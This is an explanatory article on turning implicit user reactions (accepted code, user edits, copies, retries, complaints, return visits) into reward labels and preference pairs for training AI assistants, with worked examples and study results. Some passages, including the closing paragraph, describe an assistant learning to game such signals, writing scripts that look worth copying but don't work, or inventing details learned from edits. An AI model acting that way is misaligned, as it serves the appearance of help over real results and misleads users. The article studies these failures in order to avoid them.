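Programmers can badly misjudge how much AI tools help them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real issues in large open-source projects, with AI tools allowed on 136 of them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that they took 19 percent longer with AI, mostly Cursor, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The trial used models from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current tools, but the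 misjudgement still shows that a signal can track perceived productivity without tracking actual productivity. Accept rates also failed to match time savings in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment.

Acceptance also depends on who is deciding. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions came disproportionately from programmers and projects with high past accept rates. A study reported by Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. Labels pooled across users therefore partly reflect the habits of people who accept suggestions readily. The Cursor study also found that companies merged 39 percent more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default, a measure of output that doesn't show how good the code was.

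Surviving code is harder to fake, since somebody has to leave it in place. Independent studies of open-source projects disagree about how AI-written code compares with human code:

| Study | What it compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Will It Survive?* (2026) | 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests | agents' lines are not modified sooner |
| *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) | changes to whole files | AI-generated files get about half as many in the first month |
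| *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) | sets of changes made with AI help | they need more follow-up modification |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. A file may change little because its code is good or because nobody uses it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows how much the answer depends on the method. It compares agents' lines with human lines in the same projects using the hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' lines are modified divided by the rate for human lines. For Copilot the ratio was 0.653 across 53 projects, with a 95 percent interval of 0.459 to 0.954, so its lines were modified at a rate about a third lower than human lines. For Cursor the ratio was 0.379, but with only 16 projects the interval was too wide to be informative. The intervals for OpenAI's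 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also included 1, the ratio at which there is no difference.

All of this code had already passed review, whereas Cursor's Keep Rate is measured from when the agent proposes a change. Over short periods, persistence mostly reflects whether the programmer accepted the work after trying it. Over months, it depends more on the project. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether an agent's lines would be modified than the code itself. A reward label based on long-term survival would give good code in a busy file a lower score than mediocre code in a file that rarely changes.

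## User edits in writing assistants

Copilot and Cursor measure how much of the model's code users keep. A writing assistant with a built-in editor can measure the same thing for its drafts and also store the user's replacement text. An edited email shows which words the user objected to, what she wanted in their place and which words she was willing to send, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the whole email.

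A user of a writing assistant has a reason to edit carefully, since she needs the text herself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such edits with the usual preference data, which developers pay annotators to produce.

### One email, three kinds of training data

Suppose a user asks for a short email telling her landlord that the boiler is broken. The assistant writes:

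"Dear Mr Hale, I hope you are well. The boiler in my flat is broken. Please arrange a repair."

She changes it to:

"Dear Mr Hale, The boiler in my flat has been broken since Monday. Please arrange a repair."

The usual measure of an edit's size is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Most papers count tokens, but this example counts words. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the edited version, then

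D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + d ]

where d is 0 if word i of the draft matches word j of the edited version, and 1 if not. The three options are deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. Here the distance is 9.

| Change | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut "I hope you are well" | 5 deletions | 5 |
| "is" becomes "has been" | 1 substitution, 1 insertion | 2 |
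| Add "since Monday" | 2 insertions | 2 |

A developer can use this edit in three ways. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the edited email in response to the same request. This treats every word of the edited version as correct, including the 13 that the user left alone.

The two emails can also form a preference pair, with the edited one preferred. The pair implies only that the edited email is better than the original, so it can still be useful if the user stopped editing before the email was as good as she wanted.

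Finally, the edit distance can serve as a penalty, either as the raw value of 9 or divided by the draft's 19 words, which gives about 0.47. The developer trains a model to predict this penalty for new drafts and then trains the assistant to keep it low. The penalty doesn't show what was wrong with the draft, and the deleted pleasantry adds more to it than the missing date does, though the landlord probably needs the date more.

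If the user sends the draft unchanged, the log still provides a target and a cost of 0, but no pair.

### Inferring a preference from past edits

A developer can also learn from edits without training the model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov et al., 2024) introduces CIPHER, a system that infers a user's preferences from edits. When a user edits a draft substantially, GPT-4 compares the two versions and writes a short description of the preference, such as "prefers bullet points". CIPHER stores this with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, has GPT-4 merge their descriptions into one, and adds the result to the prompt.

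This takes less compute than training a separate model for every user and avoids weakening a model that has already passed safety tests. The user can also read the description and correct it.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 texts for each task. Each type of document had a hidden style. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief and in bullet points, and summaries of news articles had to read like stories for young children. GPT-4 played the user. It first checked whether a draft fitted the hidden style and edited the draft only if it did not fit, because GPT-4 always changed something when asked to edit straight away.

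The table gives the average edit distance per text, calculated from the paper's totals.

| Method | Summaries (tokens) | Emails (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One preference, inferred from the first five edits | 326 | 123 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 193 | 162 |
| The same, with the preference reasoned out first | 204 | 121 |
| CIPHER, with five similar documents | 165 | 50 |
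| True preference in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

Using one preference for every document produced worse summaries than not learning at all, probably because a style that suited one type of document made the others worse. CIPHER did best among the learning methods, but its users still edited about five times as much as when the prompt contained the true preference. The paper reports that CIPHER reduced edits by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails, but these figures come from versions that find similar documents in different ways. The version in the table cut email edits by 68 percent.

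The preference CIPHER inferred was closer to the correct hidden style than to any other in 48 percent of summaries, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It failed most often when explaining an edit, such as by missing that the user wanted a brief text. A user who deletes three sentences might want a shorter summary, or might object to what those sentences said.

### When to imitate, compare or count

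Misra and colleagues, who include two of the CIPHER researchers, studied which of the three uses of an edit works best. Their theory assumes that edits tend to improve the text. If the ideal assistant would write version A four times as often as version B, then users turn B into A four times as often as they turn A into B:

q(A | B) / q(B | A) = π*(A) / π*(B)

Here q(A | B) is the probability that a user who is given B edits it into A, and π* is the ideal assistant. Under this assumption, pairs made from edits follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which justifies training on them as preferences.

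The theory also assumes that the user has at least some chance, γ, of turning any draft into the best possible answer. On average, an edit then shrinks the gap between the assistant's answers and the ideal ones to at most 1 − γ of its original size:

gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before editing

If the gap is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, editing leaves a gap of at most 0.10 when γ is 0.8 and at most 0.45 when γ is 0.1. A model that imitates the edited texts keeps this remaining gap, however many texts it trains on, so imitation works best when users edit thoroughly. Collecting edits of the new model's drafts and training again would shrink the gap further. With γ at 0.3, three rounds of perfect imitation would reduce it from 0.5 to about 0.17.

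Preference pairs avoid this limit, but they need logged drafts and edits varied enough to distinguish good models from bad ones. Learning from the amount of editing works best when that amount is easy to predict and the original assistant already writes ideal answers fairly often.

Because no method is always best, Misra and colleagues combined them in two ways. In early ensembling, they trained one model on the preference and imitation losses together. In late ensembling, they trained several models and chose among them during use, picking the one with the lowest value of

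average cost so far − α √(ln t / N)

where t is the number of texts so far, N is how often the system has used that model, and α sets how much to explore. The second term is large for a model with few trials, so the system keeps testing it until the evidence against it is strong.

The researchers used the CIPHER tasks with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and another language model, Qwen 3 32B, as the user. A "strong" user enforced every hidden preference, while a "weak" one enforced a random selection of them each time. They trained on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from each kind of user, then tested every model on 200 new texts with the strong user. The table gives the edit distance divided by the length of the draft. This ratio can exceed 1 when the user adds a lot of text.

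| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The summarization results fit the theory. Imitation nearly halved the amount of editing needed when the training edits were thorough, but hardly helped when they were partial. Training on preference pairs worked better than imitation with the weak user's edits on both tasks, but with the strong user's edits it made summaries worse than no training did. Models trained on pairs also often repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, so the researchers cut off repeated text before measuring.

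Combining the methods helped considerably with summaries but not with emails, where preference pairs alone did as well or better. Misra and colleagues favour late ensembling because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best method, 0.159, but early ensembling's was almost the same, at 0.161. Late ensembling was not the best method in any column of the results. They did not train on the cost because they found their version of the method hard to implement, so that part of the theory remains untested.

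In machine translation, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) got their best results by combining imitation with preference training. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, they first trained a model to imitate translations that people had corrected, then trained it to prefer those to the original machine translations.

### Simulated editors and real ones

The simulated users in both sets of experiments read every draft and edited it to match a fixed list of preferences. The experiments therefore can't show how well the methods work for people who skim, get tired or change their minds, or whether a person's preferences are stable enough to learn.

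In a small test by Gao and colleagues, three people edited 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from the version with the true preference in its prompt. They left 60 percent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 percent of the others. The researchers had told them which style to apply, so the test did not involve the editors' own preferences. The edits to CIPHER's summaries totaled 211 tokens per editor. Even if only half the summaries were CIPHER's, that is about 21 tokens each, compared with 165 for the GPT-4 user. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that GPT-4 rewrites much more than people do.

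Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. After one summary, both methods of learning from the simulated user's edits beat a system that did not learn, but then they stopped improving. With people, putting past edits in the prompt produced no detectable improvement. Keeping a running list of preferences did, but that group had only eight people, and all of them seemed to be simply cutting sentences. When the target audience was children, people's edited summaries averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's.

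Gröner and Chiou also asked participants to rate each draft's suitability from 0 to 100 before editing it. The correlation between the rating and the edit distance was only −0.32, so edit distance is a weak measure of how suitable people thought a draft was.

Of the 64 people who finished the experiment, the researchers excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes, too little time to read the instructions and ten summaries, and 16 more for leaving the first summary unchanged. In a deployed product, a draft that nobody read would look the same as a perfect one, because neither would be edited.

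### What real edits get wrong

Careless or unusual edits affect the three kinds of training data differently.

| What the user did | Edited text as target | Preference pair | Edit distance as cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the draft without reading it | teaches the draft's mistakes | none | 0, as if the draft were perfect |
| Fixed one mistake in a hurry | teaches the remaining mistakes | correct | too low |
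| Changed her mind about what to say | does not fit the request | rejects a good draft | too high |
| Made the text worse | teaches the worse version | wrong way round | penalises a good draft |

Much of the evidence on real edits comes from medicine, where doctors now use AI tools that draft notes from their conversations with patients. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9 percent of the words in 960 such notes and left 143 unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one doctor to 69.3 percent for another. Some of that range reflects specialty, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34 percent. As with accepted code suggestions, labels pooled across users would partly reflect who was editing.

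An unedited note can still contain mistakes. *For the record*, a review of these tools, warns that missing information may be especially hard for doctors to notice, because nothing on the page is wrong. Edit distance also doesn't measure reading time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which doctors given AI-drafted replies to patients spent more time reading and no less time replying.

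Some users discard the whole draft. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from a blank reply for 390 of 919 messages. Of the 529 replies that started from the AI's draft, only 227 kept more than a tenth of its text. Measuring edits only when clinicians started from the draft would miss many of the worst failures.

Even a careful edit usually falls short of what the user would have written alone. *StalePO* (2026) examined 24,220 English-to-Hindi translations that an older system had drafted and people had corrected. The corrected versions were closer to those drafts than to a newer model's translations, because the editors had fixed the drafts rather than retranslating. A model trained to imitate the corrected versions would learn some of the older system's phrasing.

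The same happens with personal writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apologies until they sounded like themselves. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but by an automatic measure the edited texts stayed closer to AI writing than to what that person wrote unaided. Participants still felt that the texts represented them. A developer who wanted to match a user's own style would do better to learn from that user's unaided writing, although most users are probably happy with a less exact match.

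Edits that make a text worse are harder to find in a log. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers scored each AI-written text before and after editing it. A developer could use such scores to discard the edits that lowered them, but users of an ordinary writing assistant don't score their texts.

### Edits the model could not have made

Training a model on answers rewritten to fit a complaint can teach it to make up details, and so can training on user edits. If a user adds "since Monday" to a draft about her broken boiler but never told the assistant when it broke, training the model to imitate her edit would teach it to invent dates.

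Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, measured how common such edits are in notes from 30,000 real medical appointments, which an AI tool had drafted and clinicians had edited. A language model flagged 57 percent of the notes as containing at least one edit that the tool's input did not support. A researcher checked 20 notes and judged 80 percent of the flags correct, which lowers the estimate to about 46 percent. Because the check was so small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 33 to 52 percent. Clinicians may make these edits because they often know things the tool does not, such as a recent test result or a conversation in the corridor.

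Jeong and colleagues could not release those notes, so they tested training on partly artificial edits. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays from public records, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written. Training on the edited summaries made the models cover more of what clinicians wrote, but also invent more information. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

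The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to find the unsupported edits and undo them before training. Models trained on these filtered edits kept much of the improvement and stayed about as faithful to the records as they were before training. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. They judged the original model's summary more faithful than that of the model trained on raw edits in eight stays, and the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the original's in nine.

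A stricter filter also removed edits that reflected one clinician's taste, such as a preference for bullet points. This made two of the three models more faithful to the records, but reduced some of the gains in coverage. The filter was unreliable, since GPT-5.5 and experts agreed on whether an edit was a matter of personal taste in only 13 of 25 cases. Gao and colleagues' approach would keep such edits but apply them only to the person who made them. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, however, edits to language style were much less common than edits to clinical facts such as orders, symptoms and prescriptions.

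## Turning mixed signals into reward labels and preference pairs

One conversation often contains several of these signals, and they can conflict. To train on the log, a developer must decide which reactions to count, which answer each reaction belongs to, and how to combine them into reward labels or preference pairs.

### One log, nine ways to label it

In this invented example, a user asks an assistant for a script that renames her holiday photos by date. The log then shows:

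1. The assistant writes script A.
2. She presses retry, and the assistant writes script B.
3. She copies all of B.
4. She writes, "It doesn't run, it says the folder doesn't exist."
5. The assistant writes a corrected version, script C.
6. She leaves without rating anything.
7. She opens the product again the next day.

| Labelling scheme | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs, unrated replies left out | none | none | none |
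| Thumbs, unrated replies labelled 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not retried | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User sent a later message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No complaint in the next message | none | 0 | none |
| User returned the next day, credited to every reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair from the retry | rejected | chosen | |
| Pair from the complaint | | rejected | chosen |

Four schemes give script B a label of 1, and two give it 0. The complaint is the best evidence because the user copied B before running it and complained afterwards. For code, it therefore makes sense to let a later reaction to a reply override an earlier one.

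The two pairs agree, since they rank C above B and B above A. But she may never have run A, so nobody knows whether it worked. It's also unclear whether C worked, because she may have left without copying it either because she only needed to change one line by hand or because she had given up. Her first message the next day would help, since a request to sort the photos by place would suggest that the script worked, while the same error message would suggest that it didn't.

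A cautious developer would label B 0, give A and C no individual labels, and keep the preference pair ranking C above B only after checking that C fixes the error. This discards most of the log, but the other schemes rely on guesses for the missing labels.

### Silence as an unknown

Most replies get no reaction, and labelling them 0 records many satisfied users as dissatisfied. Positive-unlabelled learning leaves those replies unlabelled. It trains a classifier on known positives, such as copied replies, and on a larger unlabelled set that contains both positives and negatives.

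The simplest version assumes that users copy the same share of the replies they like, whatever the reply is about. If that share is 10 percent and the model predicts a 6 percent chance of a copy, the chance that the user likes the reply is 60 percent. A model trained with silence labeled 0 then gives scores that are a tenth of the correct value but still ranks replies correctly.

A standard loss corrects the level during training:

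loss = π × (average loss on copied replies labelled 1) + (average loss on all replies labelled 0) − π × (average loss on copied replies labelled 0)

π is the share of all replies that users like. The middle term wrongly penalises the model for scoring liked replies highly, and the last term subtracts an estimate of that penalty, using copied replies as a sample of the liked ones. The developer has to supply π because it can't be determined from the log.

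The assumption of a constant copy rate fails when users copy factual answers but not friendly conversation. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate two probabilities for every reply: p, the chance that the user likes it, and t, the chance that she is in a position or mood to act. For a reply that nobody copied, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

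If p is 0.6 and t is 0.1, as might be true of casual chat, the result is 0.57. If t is 0.8, as it might be for a factual answer that people usually paste somewhere, the result falls to 0.23. The model trains on these fractions instead of zeros, updates p and t, and repeats the calculation.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with others on their simulated copies. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true preferences that each model explained.

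| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence labelled 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Correction for who acts, silence still 0 (SDR) | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Positive-unlabelled learning, constant copy rate (NNPU) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Estimates of both p and t | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

R² penalises a model whose scores are all too low, even if its ranking is right. A developer who only needs to rank several replies to the same prompt might therefore gain less than the table suggests. But the new reward model improved more than the overall level of the scores, since an assistant trained on it scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 0.84 for one whose reward model treated silence as 0.

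A deeper weakness of the method is that its formulas for p and t are symmetric, so swapping the two leaves the loss unchanged. A copy rate of 6 percent could mean that users like 60 percent of replies and copy a tenth of those, or that they like 10 percent and copy 60 percent of those. The paper proves that its loss is unbiased only if the estimated probabilities are already correct. To find out which explanation is right, a developer needs information from outside the copy log, such as judgements of a random sample of uncopied replies.

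### Undoing the effect of oversampling

Developers often oversample a rare signal, as Han and colleagues did when they raised the share of hearts from 0.1 to 10 percent. Developers then have to convert the model's scores back to get real probabilities.

The training set contained 100,000 replies with hearts and 900,000 without. In live traffic, 100,000 replies with hearts would come with 99.9 million without, so each reply without a heart in the training set represents 111 in live traffic. A score of 0.5 means that replies with and without hearts were equally common among similar training examples. In live traffic, there would be 111 such replies without a heart for every one with a heart, so the true probability of a heart is 1 in 112, or about 0.9 percent.

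In general, if π is the signal's natural share, ρ is its share in training and s is the model's score, then

true odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [ρ / (1 − ρ)]

| Score from the model | True chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The developer should convert each score to a probability before averaging. Two replies with scores of 0.01 and 0.99 average 0.5, which converts to 0.9 percent, but converting each score first gives an average of about 24 percent. The average scores that Han and colleagues published for their three versions, from 0.022 to 0.029, are therefore not forecasts of the heart rate, which was about 0.001.

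Oversampling doesn't change rankings, because a higher score always converts to a higher probability. A product that picks the best of four replies using only the heart model would pick the same reply with or without the correction. Oversampling causes problems when the developer adds scores from different signals. In this invented example, a second model predicts whether the user will send another message, and its training data was not oversampled.

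| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart score, trained at 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance of another message | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Corrected chance of a heart | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Corrected sum | 0.509 | 0.701 |

The correction reverses the choice. The corrected sum may still be wrong, because it values a heart no more than another message. Reply 1 would win again if the developer valued a heart more than about 25 times as much as a message. The uncorrected sum gives hearts a large extra weight, probably without the developer realising it.

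Adding log-odds instead of probabilities avoids this particular error. Oversampling raises the log-odds of every heart score by the same amount, ln 111 (about 4.7), so the order of the sums does not change.

### Credit for late reactions

The user returned the next day after receiving all three scripts, and a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation may be a response to something several messages earlier. The developer can give all the credit to the last reply, share it equally among the replies, or give earlier replies less. If each reply gets half the credit of the one after it, C gets 1, B gets 0.5 and A gets 0.25. The first rule ignores B's failure, and the other two reward B despite it.

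A better method is to train a model to predict the outcome from the conversation so far. Each reply's score is the change in the prediction from just before that reply to just before the next one, a period that includes the user's reaction. For the photo scripts, the predictions might be as follows.

| Moment | Predicted chance that she returns | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Before script A | 40% | |
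| After the retry, before script B | 35% | A: −5 points |
| After the complaint, before script C | 25% | B: −10 points |
| When she leaves | 45% | C: +20 points |

She did return, so the outcome was 100 percent. The method doesn't credit the remaining 55 points to any reply, which is reasonable because she may have come back for reasons unrelated to the scripts. But it needs a predictor that works on unfinished conversations, and Pang and colleagues found it hard to build one from BlenderBot's logs.

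Peng and colleagues used a simpler rule to relabel neutral WildChat messages as positive. A neutral message qualified if it was within two turns of a message in which the user was pleased and the two had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 means identical. Of the 20 relabelled cases they read, 90 percent supported the rule, although with so few cases the true share could be as low as 70 percent. Without the extra labels, their smaller reward model scored 2 points lower on the chat and maths parts of the public test RM-Bench, and about the same on code.

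The same rule would be risky for complaints. Script C closely resembles script B and comes one turn after a complaint, but it may be the reply that solved the problem.

### Comparing replies within one type of task

Users react more positively to some tasks than to others, a bias that Meta found in reactions to its AI characters. One remedy is to compare each reply's predicted rate of positive reactions with the usual rate for its task. Suppose 90 percent of reactions to role play and 50 percent of reactions to images are positive. A role-play reply with a predicted rate of 92 percent is only 0.25 above its task's usual rate in log-odds, while an image with a predicted rate of 60 percent is 0.41 above, so the image scores higher.

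This adjustment removes an unfair advantage, but it also hides real differences. If users react badly to images because the images are bad, the adjusted scores won't show it. The adjustment matters when the developer applies one minimum score to every prompt or averages scores across tasks, but not when a reward model compares several replies to the same prompt, because they all have the same norm.

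Developers can also limit how much of the data comes from one source. When choosing conversations for annotation and training, Nie and colleagues capped each character at 3 percent of the data and took at least 10 percent from first turns. Peng and colleagues found that reward models performed consistently better when datasets of the same size came from ten times as many users.

Grouping by topic can also correct a positivity rate for selection bias. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, a Cisco paper, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) sort prompts into topics automatically and weight each topic by its share of all replies instead of its share of ratings. For example, coding might make up 20 percent of replies but 60 percent of ratings. If 40 percent of coding ratings and 85 percent of all other ratings are positive, the raw positivity rate is 58 percent and the weighted rate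 is 76 percent.

The researchers tested the idea on about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored, of which 62.5 percent counted as good. They simulated users who rated between 2 and 12 percent of good answers, depending on the topic, and rated bad answers up to ten times as often. The raw positivity rate was 26 percent. Weighting by topic raised it only to about 37 percent, because dissatisfied users still rated more often within every topic. When the simulated users' rating frequency depended only on the topic, weighting came within a percentage point of the true rate.

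Correcting for the dissatisfied users is harder because the log contains too few numbers. For each topic, it gives two rates:

thumbs-up per reply = q × r

thumbs-down per reply = (1 − q) × k × r

Here q is the share of good replies, r is the share of good replies that users rate, and k is the share of bad replies that users rate, divided by r. Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so Morandi and Viswanathan assume a range of likely values for r, centred on 7 percent, and for k, centred on 2.5. Their estimate of q rose to 55 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 38 to 72. In 50 simulated runs, this interval always contained the true value, while the interval from topic weighting alone never did.

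The test favored the method, however, because the simulation drew r evenly from 2 to 12 percent, which averages exactly the 7 percent the method assumed. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 4.4 percent of all replies, and dividing that by 7 percent gives 62 percent, almost the true value, without any further modelling. Assuming an r of 5 percent would have given 87 percent, and assuming 10 percent would have given 44 percent. When the simulated users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, the method was 12.5 points off, compared with 2.5 for the raw rate.

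A company can count only thumbs-up per reply from its feedback channel. That number is q × r, where q is the share of replies that are good and r is the share of good replies that users rate. To learn r, the company has to judge the quality of some replies independently and then count how many of the good ones users rated. It therefore can't read all the facts it needs from the channel, contrary to what Morandi and Viswanathan write.

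### Pairs or single labels

A retry gives the developer two replies to the same prompt, which is what a preference pair requires. But a model trained on the retry in the photo example would learn to prefer B to A without learning that B doesn't run. The developer can reduce such errors by dropping a pair if the user later complains about the chosen reply. Differences in style can also mislead a reward model, so Nie and colleagues filtered their annotators' pairs by differences in length and emoji count.

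Complaints and edits can also yield preference pairs, as in the WildChat and writing-assistant studies. But when a user gives a thumbs-down or copies a reply, the signal applies only to that reply, and the log seldom contains another reply to the same prompt. A developer can instead train a reward model on these single-reply labels and use it to build pairs from new replies, as Peng and colleagues did.

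The reward model limits the quality of such pairs, but the developer can keep those with the widest gaps in score. When Peng and colleagues kept only the comparisons with a gap of more than 0.2 on their scale from 1 to 4, about half remained, and accuracy on the standard part of RM-Bench rose from under 80 percent to 87 percent.

Another option is to train the assistant directly on single labels. The best-known method is KTO, introduced in 2024 and named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO measures how much more likely the assistant has become to write a reply than it was before training:

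r = ln [ P(reply, now) / P(reply, before training) ]

It compares r with a reference level z, which reflects how far the assistant has drifted on average. Leaving out a scaling factor and the weights that a developer can put on good and bad examples, the loss is

for a good reply: 1 − σ(r − z)

for a bad reply: 1 − σ(z − r)

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u). Suppose the developer has labelled script B bad, z is 0.1, and the assistant is now 1.5 times as likely to write B as before. Then r is 0.41 and the loss is 0.58. If training makes B half as likely as it was originally, r is −0.69 and the loss falls to 0.31.

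KTO also handles wrong labels differently from DPO, the usual method for pairs. An example's effect on the model depends on the slope of the loss. When a label strongly contradicts the model, with a gap of 4 on the scale of r, the slope is about 0.98 for DPO but 0.02 for KTO. An accidental thumbs-down would therefore have a large effect under DPO and almost none under KTO. However, KTO also learns little from a correct label that strongly contradicts the model.

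KTO needs reliable examples of both good and bad replies, and a missing rating doesn't show which kind a reply is. If the developer counts every unrated reply as bad, the assistant will learn to avoid replies that users liked but didn't rate. KTO also had mixed results with follow-up messages.

Researchers disagree about how much a reward model loses by learning from labels on single replies instead of comparisons. Peng and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no classifier like Meta's heart model can't capture which of several replies is better. Han and colleagues found that single labels did only slightly worse in their test on public preference pairs, and they think the main difficulty is working out what a label is responding to. A single thumbs-up could be due to the prompt, an earlier reply or the latest one, while comparing two replies to the same prompt rules out the prompt as the reason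 one did better.

### Combining several signals

The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum. A developer might give script B +1 for the copy, −1 for the complaint and +1 for the return visit. The total would be +1, so B would count as a good reply. If the complaint counted −3, the total would be −1. The weights are guesses about how much each reaction should count, and with any weights, enough of one signal can cancel a warning from another.

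Another way is to train a separate reward model for each signal and add their scores only when training the assistant, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety. Each model can then use the loss and prompts that suit it, and the developer can change a signal's weight without collecting new labels. The developer can also see from the separate scores where the aims conflict. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness mostly rose together, while hearts and safety moved in opposite directions. But the developer still has to find the right weights by trial and error, and each of Meta's training runs took 256 high-end processors one to two days.

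Weak supervision estimates how reliable each signal is from how often the signals agree. Suppose each of three signals votes +1 for a good reply or −1 for a bad one, and let a be a signal's accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If the signals make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate on good and bad replies, the average product of two votes is

m₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

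and likewise for the other two combinations. Three measured averages then give three unknown accuracies, for example

a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)

Suppose copying agrees with the absence of a complaint on 62 percent of replies and with a return visit on 54 percent, and the absence of a complaint agrees with a return visit on 56 percent. The averages are 0.24, 0.08 and 0.12. Without any human labels, the formula gives estimated accuracies of 70 percent for copying, 80 percent for complaints and 60 percent for return visits. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of its accuracy, and assuming that good and bad replies are equally common, gives script B a 47 percent chance of being good.

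The result depends heavily on the signals making independent mistakes, which is unlikely for user reactions. People who enjoy a product may copy more and return more regardless of reply quality, and the formula can't distinguish this shared bias from accuracy. If the bias raised the agreement between copying and return visits from 54 to 62 percent of replies, the formula would estimate that copying is 85 percent accurate and the other two signals 67 percent. Script B would then be rated as having an 85 percent chance of being good, even though it doesn't run.

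Finally, a developer can use the signals only for selection, as Nie and colleagues did with Meta's AI characters. This suits signals whose biases the developer knows about but can't measure, though it probably limits the benefit of good signals.

Complaints would make a reasonable direct label for the photo scripts, because a script that doesn't run is a clear failure and users have a reason to report it. Copies and return visits are safer to use for selection or for comparing whole versions of the assistant.

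### Checking labels against people and live results

A developer can check a labelling scheme by having people judge a sample of the replies it covers. The sample should include replies that users didn't react to as well as those they did, and judges should see the whole conversation. If judges find that 57 of 100 randomly chosen replies with no reaction were good, a label of 0 was wrong for most of them, and the developer can use 0.57 instead. The margin of error with 100 replies is about 10 percentage points. Each type of task needs its own sample because a lack of reaction means different things in different tasks.

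The judges also make mistakes, so the check has to allow for errors. In Meta's experiment with three annotators per pair, training showed a clear benefit only on test pairs where all three agreed. Nie and colleagues also found that training on one randomly chosen annotator's choice for each pair worked as well as training only on the unanimous pairs. It therefore makes sense to collect several judgements per pair for the test set and accept noisier labels for training.

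That advice applies only to random mistakes. More data from users who reward farewells would just teach the farewell more firmly.

The test should also match the reward model's job. A model that will choose between replies to the same prompt should be tested on such replies, which side-by-side choices and retries can supply. For example, a model trained on users' copying of replies should also tend to pick the answer that users choose when they see two. A model whose scores serve as probabilities should be checked for calibration, meaning that outcomes it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. After rescaling each model's confidence on half of the test data, Peng and colleagues found an average gap of 2.8 percentage points between their model's confidence and its accuracy in choosing between two answers, compared with 8.8 for a conventional reward model.

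Agreement with judges still doesn't show that a label will improve the product. To test that, a developer can train two versions of the assistant that differ only in whether the reward includes the new label, then compare them in an A/B test. The main measure should not be part of the label. For an assistant that writes scripts, it could be the share of users who report the same error again within a day. If users copy more of the new version's scripts but report just as many repeated errors, training on the label has led the assistant to write scripts that look worth copying but don't work any better.
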